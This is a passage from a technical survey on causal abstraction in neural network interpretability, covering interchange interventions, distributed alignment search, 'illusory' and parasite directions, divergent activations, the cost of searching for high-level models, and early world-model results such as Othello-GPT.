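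They proved that the answer is any invertible function within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, provided that one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which variable. These functions can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Any change outside this class, even a linear one, breaks at least one abstraction. In the earlier example, copying a single neuron failed after the 20-degree rotation because the rotation mixed two variables that should have had separate coordinates.

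Suppose two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are separate variables. We replace the first with $y_1$, which records whether the two bits differ, and keep the second as $y_2$. No information is lost. But setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, and this is no longer the same as fixing a variable at a chosen value. (A particular abstraction may survive such mixing. If a high-level variable records only whether two bits differ, flipping both of them changes nothing.)

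This result is useful because two researchers who find the same blocks do not need to agree on the coordinates inside them. It does not depend on linear storage, but it assumes that someone has already found the right blocks. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is about how those blocks are chosen, and in their construction every block identifies the entire input. Zaghw and colleagues mention methods that can provably recover blocks, but these need other assumptions, such as that the blocks are statistically independent.

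### New inputs and untrained networks

If the map in the theorem is a lookup table, it should fail on inputs that are not in the table. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the sentences about gifts. Their main experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. When they tested with different names too, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still had perfect IIA, and the linear map had reasonably high IIA.

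This is encouraging because it separates a trained network from an untrained one without assuming that the network stores information linearly. It also shows that the usual way of holding out data can be too weak, since a researcher who only kept the sentences separate would have accepted an alignment for the untrained network.

Testing on new inputs does not always reveal that a map is too flexible, though. In the equality task, every object is a random vector, so the test objects were new to the map, but it still scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. Nonlinear maps also fitted both the overlapping and the factored model on new objects. This is probably because comparing two vectors is a simple rule that the map can learn and apply by itself. Names are harder because a map that has only learned particular names has no rule to apply to new ones.

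A useful control is to repeat the search on an untrained network. If the score is just as high there, it isn't evidence of anything training produced. This control would have revealed that problem with the near-perfect nonlinear scores on Pythia, and it requires no assumption about storage. But it can't settle which of two high-level models is right for the same trained network. Both the overlapping and the factored model might score far better on a trained network than on a random one, even though at most one of them describes how that network was trained to compute the answer.

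### Does every network really implement every algorithm?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute how serious a problem it is. They compare it to an old problem in the philosophy of mind. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects its states to the computation's states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. One response was to require that the mapping also preserve cause and effect. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

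They respond by separating implementation from explanation. They are willing to say that the network implements every one of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because anyone who has the map can set a high-level variable and always get the predicted result. But an implementation can exist without explaining much, since a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations.

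For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. If the child uses the algorithm with both relations, the child should also succeed when the faces are replaced with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. A mapping that works only for the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

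They also find it reassuring that the maps are hard to learn, but they overstate the difficulty when they write that even reversible networks could not learn them. Reversible networks did fail to learn the map for the model that stores the first object's identity, but they learned near-perfect maps for the other two models of the equality task.

The distinction between implementation and explanation seems right, and a verifier needs the kind of explanation that Geiger and colleagues describe, because a verifier has to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested. The map from the theorem offers control instead. A researcher can use it to make the addition network output 10, but only because someone chose activations that produce 10. This adds nothing to what we know about the network when nobody intervenes.

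For that, they think the map should pick out representations native to how the network works. They see linearity as a partial guide to this, expect that some networks will need more complicated shapes, and say that we also need to understand how networks learn. Tests on new kinds of input can support a map without any of these assumptions, but only for the kinds of input tested. Beyond those, trusting the high-level model means trusting that the map reads a variable the network already uses, rather than computing that variable itself.

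## Can an intervention succeed by a path the network does not use?

Linear maps are too simple to hold a lookup table, but they can still join two unrelated parts of a network. The swap then changes the output as the high-level model predicts, but through a path that carries no information when nobody intervenes. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often this happens and whether it is a problem.

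### Waking a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that copies its input to explain the problem. On input $x$, its three hidden neurons hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so it always equals $x$. The first neuron is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because changing it would change the output but it is 0 for every input, so only the third carries the input to the output.

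Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping either the first or the second neuron alone does not change the output. But swapping along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as swapping the third neuron would give. The swap uses the difference in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is connected but normally dormant.

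Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model again had to name who receives a gift. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give something away, GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 sits between these two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to search it for a single direction that carries the position signal, and for comparison they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

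The table shows the percentage of GPT-2's preference for the correct name that each swap removed. At 100%, GPT-2 has no preference between the two names on average.

| Swapped part | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 47 | 141 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14 | 128 |
| All activations at that place | −8 | 124 |

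In the feed-forward part, most of the effect depended on directions that the next set of weights ignores. There are plenty of these, because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. (Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there the researchers removed whatever three of the name-copying heads do not read.)

When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the untrained-network control from the previous section, applied to one layer. The result suggests that the direction exists because of the layer's position, not because of anything the layer learned. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

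### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent things. Inputs make activations vary in some directions, and later weights ignore some directions, but there is no reason for the two sets to be perpendicular. A representation that the network uses can therefore have a large disconnected part.

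In the tiny network, even the third neuron points mostly in directions that do not affect the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this disconnected part lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the one neuron that both sides consider genuine.

This number depends on whether we stretch the remainder back to length one after removing the disconnected part. A swap along a direction requires this step, but Wu and colleagues omit it. If we include it, the output is 5 again, so the third neuron passes. (According to a footnote in the reply, stretching would make the result worse, but the arithmetic shows that it improves the result.) Unfortunately, the combination of the first two neurons now passes as well, because the output depends on only one direction, and a swap along that direction always transfers the whole output. So we can't tell from the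 tiny network whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions and the test did separate the two locations.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard the swap in the feed-forward part as a failure to find anything, because it changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Anyone relying on IIA would have dismissed that location. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that moves the preference halfway still matters. In a second experiment, they had used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, again through a largely disconnected direction. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction in this experiment came from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. This objection is fair, but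 it does not apply to the first experiment, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

The two sides agree about the algebra. What remained in dispute was whether a swap that works in this way reveals something about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that it is hard to define the true explanation of a network's behaviour. If we rotate the coordinates of the tiny network, the combined direction looks like the one that carries the signal, and two other directions look disconnected and dormant. Likewise, the feed-forward part of layer 8 might contain two genuine position signals that normally cancel out. They think this unlikely, partly because the same would have to be true of so many layers. (Atticus Geiger, one of the authors of the reply, is also an author of the 2024 version of the paper.)

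### States that no input produces

The swap in the tiny network produced the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent and find that they are common. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that among convex shapes, only boxes lined up with the swapped coordinates avoid this problem. They also tested three popular kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca, and found divergence in all three.

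Divergence can be harmless when a swap moves the activations only in directions that the rest of the network does not use, because the movement does not affect the output. But Grant and colleagues stress that whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since the same movement could still mislead someone about the network's intermediate steps.

In a constructed example of a harmful intervention, a small network has three hidden units and answers A if any of them is active. Each A input activates one of the first two units, and no input activates the third. A common way to turn a B input into an A input is to add the average difference between the two classes. On one of the two B inputs, this activates only the third unit. The network then answers A, as the experimenter intended, but through a unit that real A inputs never activate.

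The damage can also stay hidden in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, which depends partly on a signal from the context. When the signal is below 0.75, the altered network answers A and nothing seems wrong. Between 0.75 and 1, it answers C, which the unaltered network would never do at those values. Because nobody can test every context, an experimenter might test only those with a weak signal and miss the problem.

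One remedy is to train the alignment to avoid divergence. Grant and colleagues take inputs whose high-level variables already have the values the swap should produce, average the natural activations on those inputs, and penalise swapped activations that are far from this average. On Alpaca, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On an artificial task, training for closeness alone cut divergence by more than three quarters and kept IIA above 99 per cent. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

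This makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence.

### Parasite features

An intervention can also mislead without producing unusual activations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that writes good English. The neuron records whether the sentence's subject is male or female, but nothing reads it, so the model behaves exactly as before. English verbs don't depend on gender, so "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" are both followed by "is". Yet a rotation can make it seem that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

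Let the first coordinate be the unused gender signal, with −1 for male and 1 for female. The second coordinate controls the verb, which becomes plural above 0.5. The base sentence is about a man, with state (−1, 0), and the source is about a woman, with state (1, 0). Both have singular verbs. Now swap along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(-1,0) + \frac{1-(-1)}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

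The second coordinate is now 1, so the verb turns plural, although the two sentences differed only in gender.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It links a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, to a steering direction, which changes the output, even though the network does not connect the two. The directions Makelov and colleagues found are a special case. In general, a parasite's discriminative direction need not be disconnected. A real language model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", for example, so removing the disconnected part may not expose the link. The steering direction also need not be dormant. A sentence about keys has no gender and a plural verb, so its state could well be (0, 1). The swap would then produce a state that often occurs in the network, and a measure of divergence could miss the parasite.

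### When a parasite must exist

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some invertible linear map makes a parasite pass every interchange intervention. A swap of one coordinate under such a map has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w$$

The intervention reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and writes the result along $w$. A parasite reads along the discriminative direction and writes partly along the steering direction.

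The theorem has three conditions. First, some steering direction must give one kind of output beyond a threshold on one side and the other kind beyond a threshold on the other side. Second, some discriminative direction, not parallel to the steering direction, must cleanly separate the two groups of inputs. Third, the spread within each group must be small enough relative to the gap between the groups. The map can then amplify the difference between groups until it pushes the output over the threshold, while differences within a group stay too small to do so.

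With a rotation, the read direction $r$ and the write direction $w$ must be the same, so the map can't amplify anything. Suppose the gender signal is only −0.4 or 0.4. A swap along the diagonal raises the second coordinate by 0.4, the most any angle can achieve, and this is below the threshold. A linear map that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 1) raises it by 0.8, which exceeds the threshold.

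Sutter and colleagues prove a version for rotations, but it requires the two groups to be much further apart. Half the gap between them must exceed the threshold plus the largest value that ordinary inputs reach along the steering direction. Each group must also vary little along both directions.

The proofs also rely on a condition missing from the list, which is that the network must give the output the high-level model predicts when there is no intervention. The gender example fails this condition. Its high-level model predicts a singular verb for a male subject and a plural verb for a female subject. If both sentences are about women, it predicts a plural verb, but the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular. The parasite passes three of the four combinations of base and source. Anyone could reject this high-level model by reading a few of the network's ordinary sentences.

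### Gender and verbs, carrying and sums

To find parasites in real language models, Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map than the rotation in DAS. Their map rotates the activations and then applies an invertible linear transformation to only the first two coordinates.

Researchers trained the map on Pythia-1B to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb. On new sentences, swapping gender made the intended verb form considerably more likely, with the strongest effect in layer 4. An ordinary rotation also had some effect, but a less consistent one. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, and the best rotation raised the odds of the intended verb about twelvefold. The rotation's success is a bad sign for standard DAS, since nobody believes the model uses gender this way.

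The other case is more worrying because the high-level model is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might add 7 and 4, carry the 1, and add it to the tens. If so, replacing that carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. This carry variable comes from the MIB benchmark, and searches using rotations could not find it. With the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a subspace in layer 20 where the swap produced the predicted answer almost every time.

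The map's success in changing the sum by 10 isn't good evidence that Llama carries the 1 and that rotations are too simple to show it. Sutter and colleagues also trained the same kind of map to change the sum by each number from 1 to 9 when they swapped the carry. All of these worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time, even though no sensible method of addition changes the sum by, say, 7 when there is a carry.

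They also found a parasite in a sentiment task, where Llama classified sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. Swapping in the signal for food from a sentence about breakfast made "negative" about 37 times more probable relative to "positive", although both sentences were positive.

### How to check for a parasite

Because the extra linear map acts on only two coordinates, Sutter and colleagues could plot the subspace's effect on the output. They chose points across the plane, moved the activations of a random prompt to each point, and recorded how the output changed.

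For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the prompts lay where they should, with singular subjects in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. In the two parasitic cases, both groups of prompts lay in a middle region where the output did not change. The groups were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The worked example is similar in that the sentences differ from left to right, but only moving up or down affects the verb.

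Deleting the carry subspace lowered Llama's accuracy at addition only slightly, from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13. The carry subspace may therefore matter slightly more than a random one, but Llama can add without it.

Both checks have limits. A picture works for two dimensions, but many alignments use dozens or hundreds. Perpendicular directions suggest, but do not prove, that the network doesn't connect them, and Sutter and colleagues do not have a complete definition of independent directions. Deleting a part may cause only a small drop in accuracy even if the network was using it, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts. Deletion doesn't help in the gender case, because the network has no ability to lose.

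Feucht and colleagues found that Llama combines the two numbers in layer 18. If Llama uses a carry, it might have finished using it by layer 20, and deleting what is left of the signal would do little harm. The experiments show that this subspace is weak evidence for the carry, but they don't rule out that Llama computes one. Sutter and colleagues add that the carry could be stored nonlinearly.

Tracing what writes to a direction and what reads from it can provide evidence that the network uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues traced their residual-stream direction and found that the heads already known to signal the repeated name's position wrote to it. It also closely resembled the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. This evidence is much more convincing than a high IIA alone, but they could gather it only because other researchers had already worked out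 most of the circuit by hand.

### A parasite in an extracted model

Suppose a collision-avoidance network records whether the other aircraft is approaching but uses only distance to determine whether to turn. In the test inputs, nearby aircraft are always approaching and distant ones never are. An intervention could connect the unused approach signal to the direction that controls the turn. The extracted model, "turn if the other aircraft is approaching", would then correctly predict the network's output for every test input and every swap between test inputs.

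A verifier using this model would conclude that the network turns away from a distant aircraft approaching at high speed, when in fact the network would fly straight on. One ordinary test with such an aircraft, without any intervention, would reveal the error, but someone would have to think of running it. High IIA makes people less likely to try it, because it seems to show that the network already uses the closing signal.

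Ordinary tests can't show whether Llama uses a carry, because every correct method of addition gives the same sums. A model that wrongly includes a carry is therefore good enough for someone who only needs to verify sums, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict Llama's mistakes. It implies that a fault in the carry makes the answer wrong by exactly 10, and that repairing the carry would fix the answer. If Llama adds in some other way, neither has to be true.

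## What does it cost to find the right high-level model?

Every test so far started from a high-level model that someone had already proposed. To extract a model from a network that nobody understands, researchers have to find both the model and where the network represents each of the model's variables. Locating the variables takes a lot of computation but is manageable. The search for the model is far larger, and there is no general method for it.

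Suppose a language model has 12 layers and the prompt has 15 tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who tries distributed alignment search (DAS) with three subspace sizes at every layer and token has to train 12 × 15 × 3 = 540 rotations for each high-level variable.

Even when the right variables have already been identified, there are many possible high-level models. Each has a graph without loops, whose arrows show which variables determine which others. There are 29,281 such graphs on five labelled variables and about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ on ten. Knowing the order in which the network computes the variables would reduce these numbers to 1,024 and about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$. Each graph also allows many rules for how its variables depend on each other. If all the variables are yes-or-no, one that depends on two others can follow any of 16 rules, and one that depends on three can follow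 any of 256.

In practice, people skip most of this search by using what they know about the task. Wu and colleagues tested only four models of how Alpaca checks a price, each a way a person might do it. This approach doesn't help if nobody knows how to do the task. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives the example of a network that solves protein folding.

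### Finding where a variable sits

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) timed a full DAS search on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, as it answered multiple-choice questions about colours. The search was for two variables, the position of the right option and the letter that labels it. It covered only the last token, but tried ten subspace sizes in every layer for each variable. These 520 runs took eight and a half hours, about a minute each. At that rate, the 540 runs in the example would take nine hours for a single variable, and a larger network would take longer.

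Their own method, PLOT, first measures the effect of each candidate site in the network, then uses the results to choose which sites to examine closely. A site can be a whole layer, a group of neurons or a group of principal components. For a set of base and source inputs, PLOT records how much swapping each variable changes the high-level model's output, and how much swapping each site changes the network's output. The list of changes for a variable or site is its effect signature.

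In the network that adds three numbers, the base (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 6. With the source (7, 4, 5), swapping $X + Y$ raises the output by 8 and swapping $Y + Z$ raises it by 4. With the source (4, 5, 6), both swaps raise it by 6. The signatures are therefore (8, 6) for $X + Y$ and (4, 6) for $Y + Z$. If swapping a group of neurons raises the output by 7 with the first source and by 6 with the second, the group's signature is at a squared distance of 1 from that of $X + Y$ and 9 from that of $Y + Z$, so the group matches $X + Y$ better.

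PLOT matches all variables and sites at once using optimal transport, a technique for moving material from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. Each variable has the same amount of weight to distribute among the sites, and PLOT minimizes the total squared distance between signatures, with each distance multiplied by the weight sent. It then uses a second set of input pairs to choose how many of the top sites to swap and how strongly, and a third set to test the result.

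In ordinary optimal transport, every site must receive its share of the weight, even if it has nothing to do with either variable. With two variables and 26 layers, this method chose layer 6 for the position of the right option in all five runs, but swapping there never gave the predicted answer. Chang and colleagues therefore let irrelevant sites go unmatched. The method then chose layer 17 or 19, where swapping the whole layer gave the predicted answer in 68 to 78 per cent of cases.

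For larger networks, PLOT matches whole layers first and then looks for smaller parts within the best layer. One can also use PLOT only to choose the layer and then train DAS there. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in per cent and the running time. The PLOT results for the last two tasks use two stages and principal components.

| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS everywhere |
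|---|---|---|---|
| Do both pairs match, or neither? (48 neurons) | 99.3, 4 seconds | not tested | 99.7, 184 seconds |
| Adding 4-bit binary numbers (small recurrent network) | 93.6, 20 seconds | 99.1, 15 seconds | 99.1, 55 seconds |
| Colour questions (Gemma-2-2B) | 86.1, 68 minutes | 87.5, 25 minutes | 89.6, 510 minutes |

A twentyfold speedup is worth a loss of two points, but optimal transport may not account for much of it. Chang and colleagues also tried scoring each site directly by its IIA and weighting the sites accordingly. When both methods searched groups of neurons in Gemma, direct scoring reached 85.3 per cent in 24 minutes. Optimal transport reached 83.3 per cent in 49 minutes, or 86.2 per cent in 41 minutes with a different kind of signature. An older method, which learns which principal components to swap, reached 85.7 per cent in 15 minutes. The speedup probably comes mostly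 from not training rotations in layers that a faster test can rule out.

Copying a whole layer from one run to another takes less compute than DAS, but it can rule out the right layer. Suppose one layer of the addition network stores $X + Y$ and $Z$ separately. If we copy the whole layer from the run on (7, 4, 5) into the run on (1, 2, 3), both values change and the network outputs 11 + 5 = 16. The high-level model predicts 11 + 3 = 14, because only $X + Y$ changes there. The test rejects the layer even though it stores $X + Y$ and DAS could have found it there.

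### Learning the position as well

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose which tokens to swap between the base and source prompts and to produce the subspace to swap. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the language model's activations on both prompts. The user still chooses the layer.

The HyperDAS paper tests its method on Llama3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity. A method does well on RAVEL if swapping the country in the model's representation of a city changes the country that the model names but not, say, the city's language. HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always swapped the last token of the name. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training DAS on the same task, which is less than running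 DAS separately at three positions.

A search this flexible can score well without locating anything. The second network could detect whether the prompt asks about the attribute it is supposed to change, and make an effective swap only when it does. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding from that network the part of the prompt that asks about an attribute.

If a token holds a city's country, one should be able to both read and set the country there. But when names had three tokens, HyperDAS usually copied information from the last token of the source name into the second-to-last token of the base name. A version that had to treat the source and base prompts alike scored only 76.9, hardly better than DAS. Most of this drop came from the verbs in the benchmark, and the restricted version did slightly better on cities. HyperDAS's higher score may therefore partly reflect better steering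 of Llama, though probably not for every kind of fact.

None of these shortcuts guarantees the best site. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) points out that many proposed applications of neural networks depend on whether circuit discovery is feasible. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that it is. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that understanding a circuit is computationally hard even without many practical obstacles, and that approximating the answer doesn't avoid the difficulty. Such proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks may be easier, but that would need separate evidence.

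### Building the model from its failures

If a high-level model fails, the pattern of failures may reveal which variable is missing. Li and colleagues built a model this way using their buckets, which are groups of inputs that interchange successfully with each other. They returned to the logic task in which GPT-2 is given three pairs of symbols. Let $p$ mean that the first pair differs, $q$ that the second pair differs, and $r$ that the third pair matches. The correct answer is "($p$ and $q$) or $r$". A network could get the same answers by computing "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)".

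The first high-level model had only the final answer as a variable, aligned with the early location that actually held only $r$. Besides the bucket of inputs where "$p$ and $q$" is false, there was a second where it is true, so the answer is always "true". Swaps within this second bucket should leave the answer unchanged, and they do. Swaps between the buckets can fail. For example, if $r$ is false in both inputs and "$p$ and $q$" is true only in the source, the high-level model predicts that the answer becomes "true", but copying $r$ leaves it "false".

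The two buckets differ in whether "$p$ and $q$" is true, so Li and colleagues added that as a variable. DAS found it almost perfectly at one location and partially at an earlier one. When they repeated the procedure at the earlier location, the buckets differed in $p$. They could then make the last split, dividing "$p$ and $q$" into $p$ and $q$, which completed a three-level model of the formula. A separate DAS search also found $p$ at the earlier location.

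Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 computes "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" rather than the equivalent formula. The close match for "$p$ and $q$" supports this, and a search for "$p$ or $r$" at the same locations would test it more directly.

Each round requires a new DAS search over layers and positions, then a swap in both directions between every pair of inputs, which is about 260,000 swaps for 512 inputs. The next step, finding the largest bucket, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

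The harder limitation is that somebody has to recognise what separates the buckets. The researchers could check the truth values of $p$, $q$ and $r$ because they had written the task. In a network that predicts protein folding, the buckets might differ in a property that nobody has named. Li and colleagues describe the method as a structured program search, which needs a specified task and a candidate abstraction to start from.

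### Learning the model without a hypothesis

Saulus and colleagues try to do without the hypothesis. They make a low-rank assumption, that many low-level variables influence each other only through a few hidden factors, and learn these factors from data. One neuron influences another if some factor takes input from the first and sends output to the second. Among 96 neurons, there are 9,120 ordered pairs that could have an arrow between them. Using three factors reduces the problem to 576 yes-or-no choices about whether each neuron feeds each factor and whether each factor feeds each neuron.

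They prove that if the low-level system has this structure, the factors form a causal model that satisfies the equation for exact transformation for any distribution of outside inputs. They also prove when the factors are unique, because the result would be of little use if many sets of factors fitted the data equally well.

The connections are unique, apart from the numbering of the factors, if every factor has anchors, meaning at least one variable that feeds into only that factor and at least one that receives input from only that factor. Even then, a factor's values could be relabelled in any invertible way. If each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, only its scale and zero point remain open, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Recovering the low-level graph from data requires further assumptions, such as that there are no hidden common causes.

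Anchors allow more overlap than constructive abstraction does, because most neurons may serve several factors. But in an ordinary network, each neuron usually has some influence on every neuron in the next layer, so anchors will be rare unless one ignores weak connections. The proofs also assume that the researcher knows the number of factors, which is part of what one would want to discover.

Saulus and colleagues tested small artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. For each system, they trained 60 models and kept the one that best predicted validation data while meeting the constraints. Where the factors are theoretically recoverable up to scale and zero point, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. This is less impressive than it looks, because randomly mixing the learned factors with each other in a subset of these tests still gave correlations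 of about 0.6. When all the rules were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

They also tried the method on five networks trained to recognise multiples of 6, each with 96 hidden neurons. One would expect such a network to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One learned factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. For divisibility by 3, a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave only 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7. The method may have missed the second check, or the networks may use another strategy. Like probe results, these are correlations, and Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to intervene on the factors and see whether the output changes as predicted.

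A less ambitious approach is to name some of the variables and let an algorithm find the rest. Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026), in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, start from a known low-level graph and a few high-level variables, such as a treatment and an outcome. If the treatment and outcome share a cause that the high-level model omits, the model's estimate of the treatment's effect can be wrong. Their algorithm lists every way of adding variables that removes all such hidden common causes without adding any unnecessary variables.

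Several such additions can exist. Massidda and colleagues prove that at most one of them satisfies a further condition on the coefficients of the high-level model, and their method finds that one if its regressions are exact. The low-level graph of a neural network is known, which helps. But the theory covers only linear systems, and the experiments used synthetic ones.

### Letting AI agents propose and test hypotheses

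AI agents can already do much of this work. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.7, generate hypotheses, run experiments, verify the evidence and revise. They can choose from 32 interpretability methods. The system completed four case studies, too few to estimate how often it would succeed on a new problem.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks involving sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart in the activations, but fell well short of it at steering the network through interventions. Success depended on testing hypotheses rigorously, designing informative counterexamples and reading the results correctly, rather than on exploring more.

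*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found something similar for agents that explain a circuit someone else has already located. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on evidence, and most failures came when they tried to validate those hypotheses. Well-known circuits make poor tests because an agent may remember the published explanation. For instance, an agent could propose the carry in addition only because textbooks mention it.

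If these results hold more widely, agents will make hypotheses easy to generate before they can test them reliably. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) instructs an agent to propose two to five hypotheses after every new result and to validate them on new prompts. At that rate, twenty experiments would produce 40 to 100 hypotheses.

### Why many attempts produce false passes

Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test. If we test 100 wrong hypotheses and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. With 540 hypotheses, the chance is over 99 per cent.

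Choosing the highest-scoring of many alignments also tends to inflate its score. Suppose 540 alignments all have a true IIA of 80 per cent, and we measure each on its own random sample of 200 pairs. By luck alone, the best will probably score about 88 per cent. If we then test that alignment on 200 new pairs, we should expect about 80 per cent. This is why Chang and colleagues use separate pairs for fitting, choosing and testing. For the colour questions, they also make sure that no two of these sets share a base question.

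More test pairs can control this kind of luck. If we fix a list of $H$ hypotheses before looking at the test pairs, and draw the pairs independently, a standard bound gives the number of pairs $n$ that is enough to measure every IIA on the list to within 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2H/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2}$$

Testing takes about 740 pairs for one hypothesis, 2,000 for 540 hypotheses, and only about 9,300 for a set with one hypothesis for every graph on ten variables. The obstacle to a huge search is therefore the computing needed to run each hypothesis on the test data, rather than the amount of data.

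But more pairs don't help if they can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis from the right one, as with the two models of addition and runs of consecutive numbers. A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include one that is wrong in a way the test can't detect. The final test therefore needs new kinds of input, and pairs on which the surviving hypotheses make different predictions.

Reporting separate scores for pairs that change the variable and pairs that leave it the same also helps, because it exposes locations that have no effect on the output. Chang and colleagues do this in their two smaller tasks.

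The untrained-network control has to cover the whole search as well. If someone reports the best of 540 alignments on a trained network, the fair comparison is the best of 540 on an untrained one, chosen by the same rules. A single run on the untrained network would make the trained one look better than it should.

An agent that revises its hypothesis after seeing a test result has used those test pairs as part of its search. Researchers therefore need to withhold a final set of pairs from the agent and record how many hypotheses it tried. If the chosen model fails on the final set and the agent resumes its search, they need a new final set to test the next model.

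## What has been recovered from networks trained on known worlds?

When nobody knows how an environment works, a wrong model of it can go unnoticed even after a long search, because there is nothing to compare it with. Researchers therefore also train networks on board games, mazes and street maps, where they know every rule. They can then check whether a network represents the current state correctly and has the right rules for what happens next.

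Researchers can use the true rules to check claims about the environment, but they still need interventions to test claims about what a network computes. Li and colleagues, who used the robot vacuum cleaner example to define world models, call a world model causally complete if its state determines the network's entire output. A weaker kind determines only some aspect of the output. If researchers change one feature inside a network and the output changes as expected, that is evidence for the weaker kind. None of the studies in this section tested a complete high-level model, which would require interchange interventions on all its variables, including those that hold the next state.

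### Board games and mazes

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares such as C5 and D6, with no board and no rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. The rate was only 0.02 per cent when the training data left out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, so the network had not simply memorised games.

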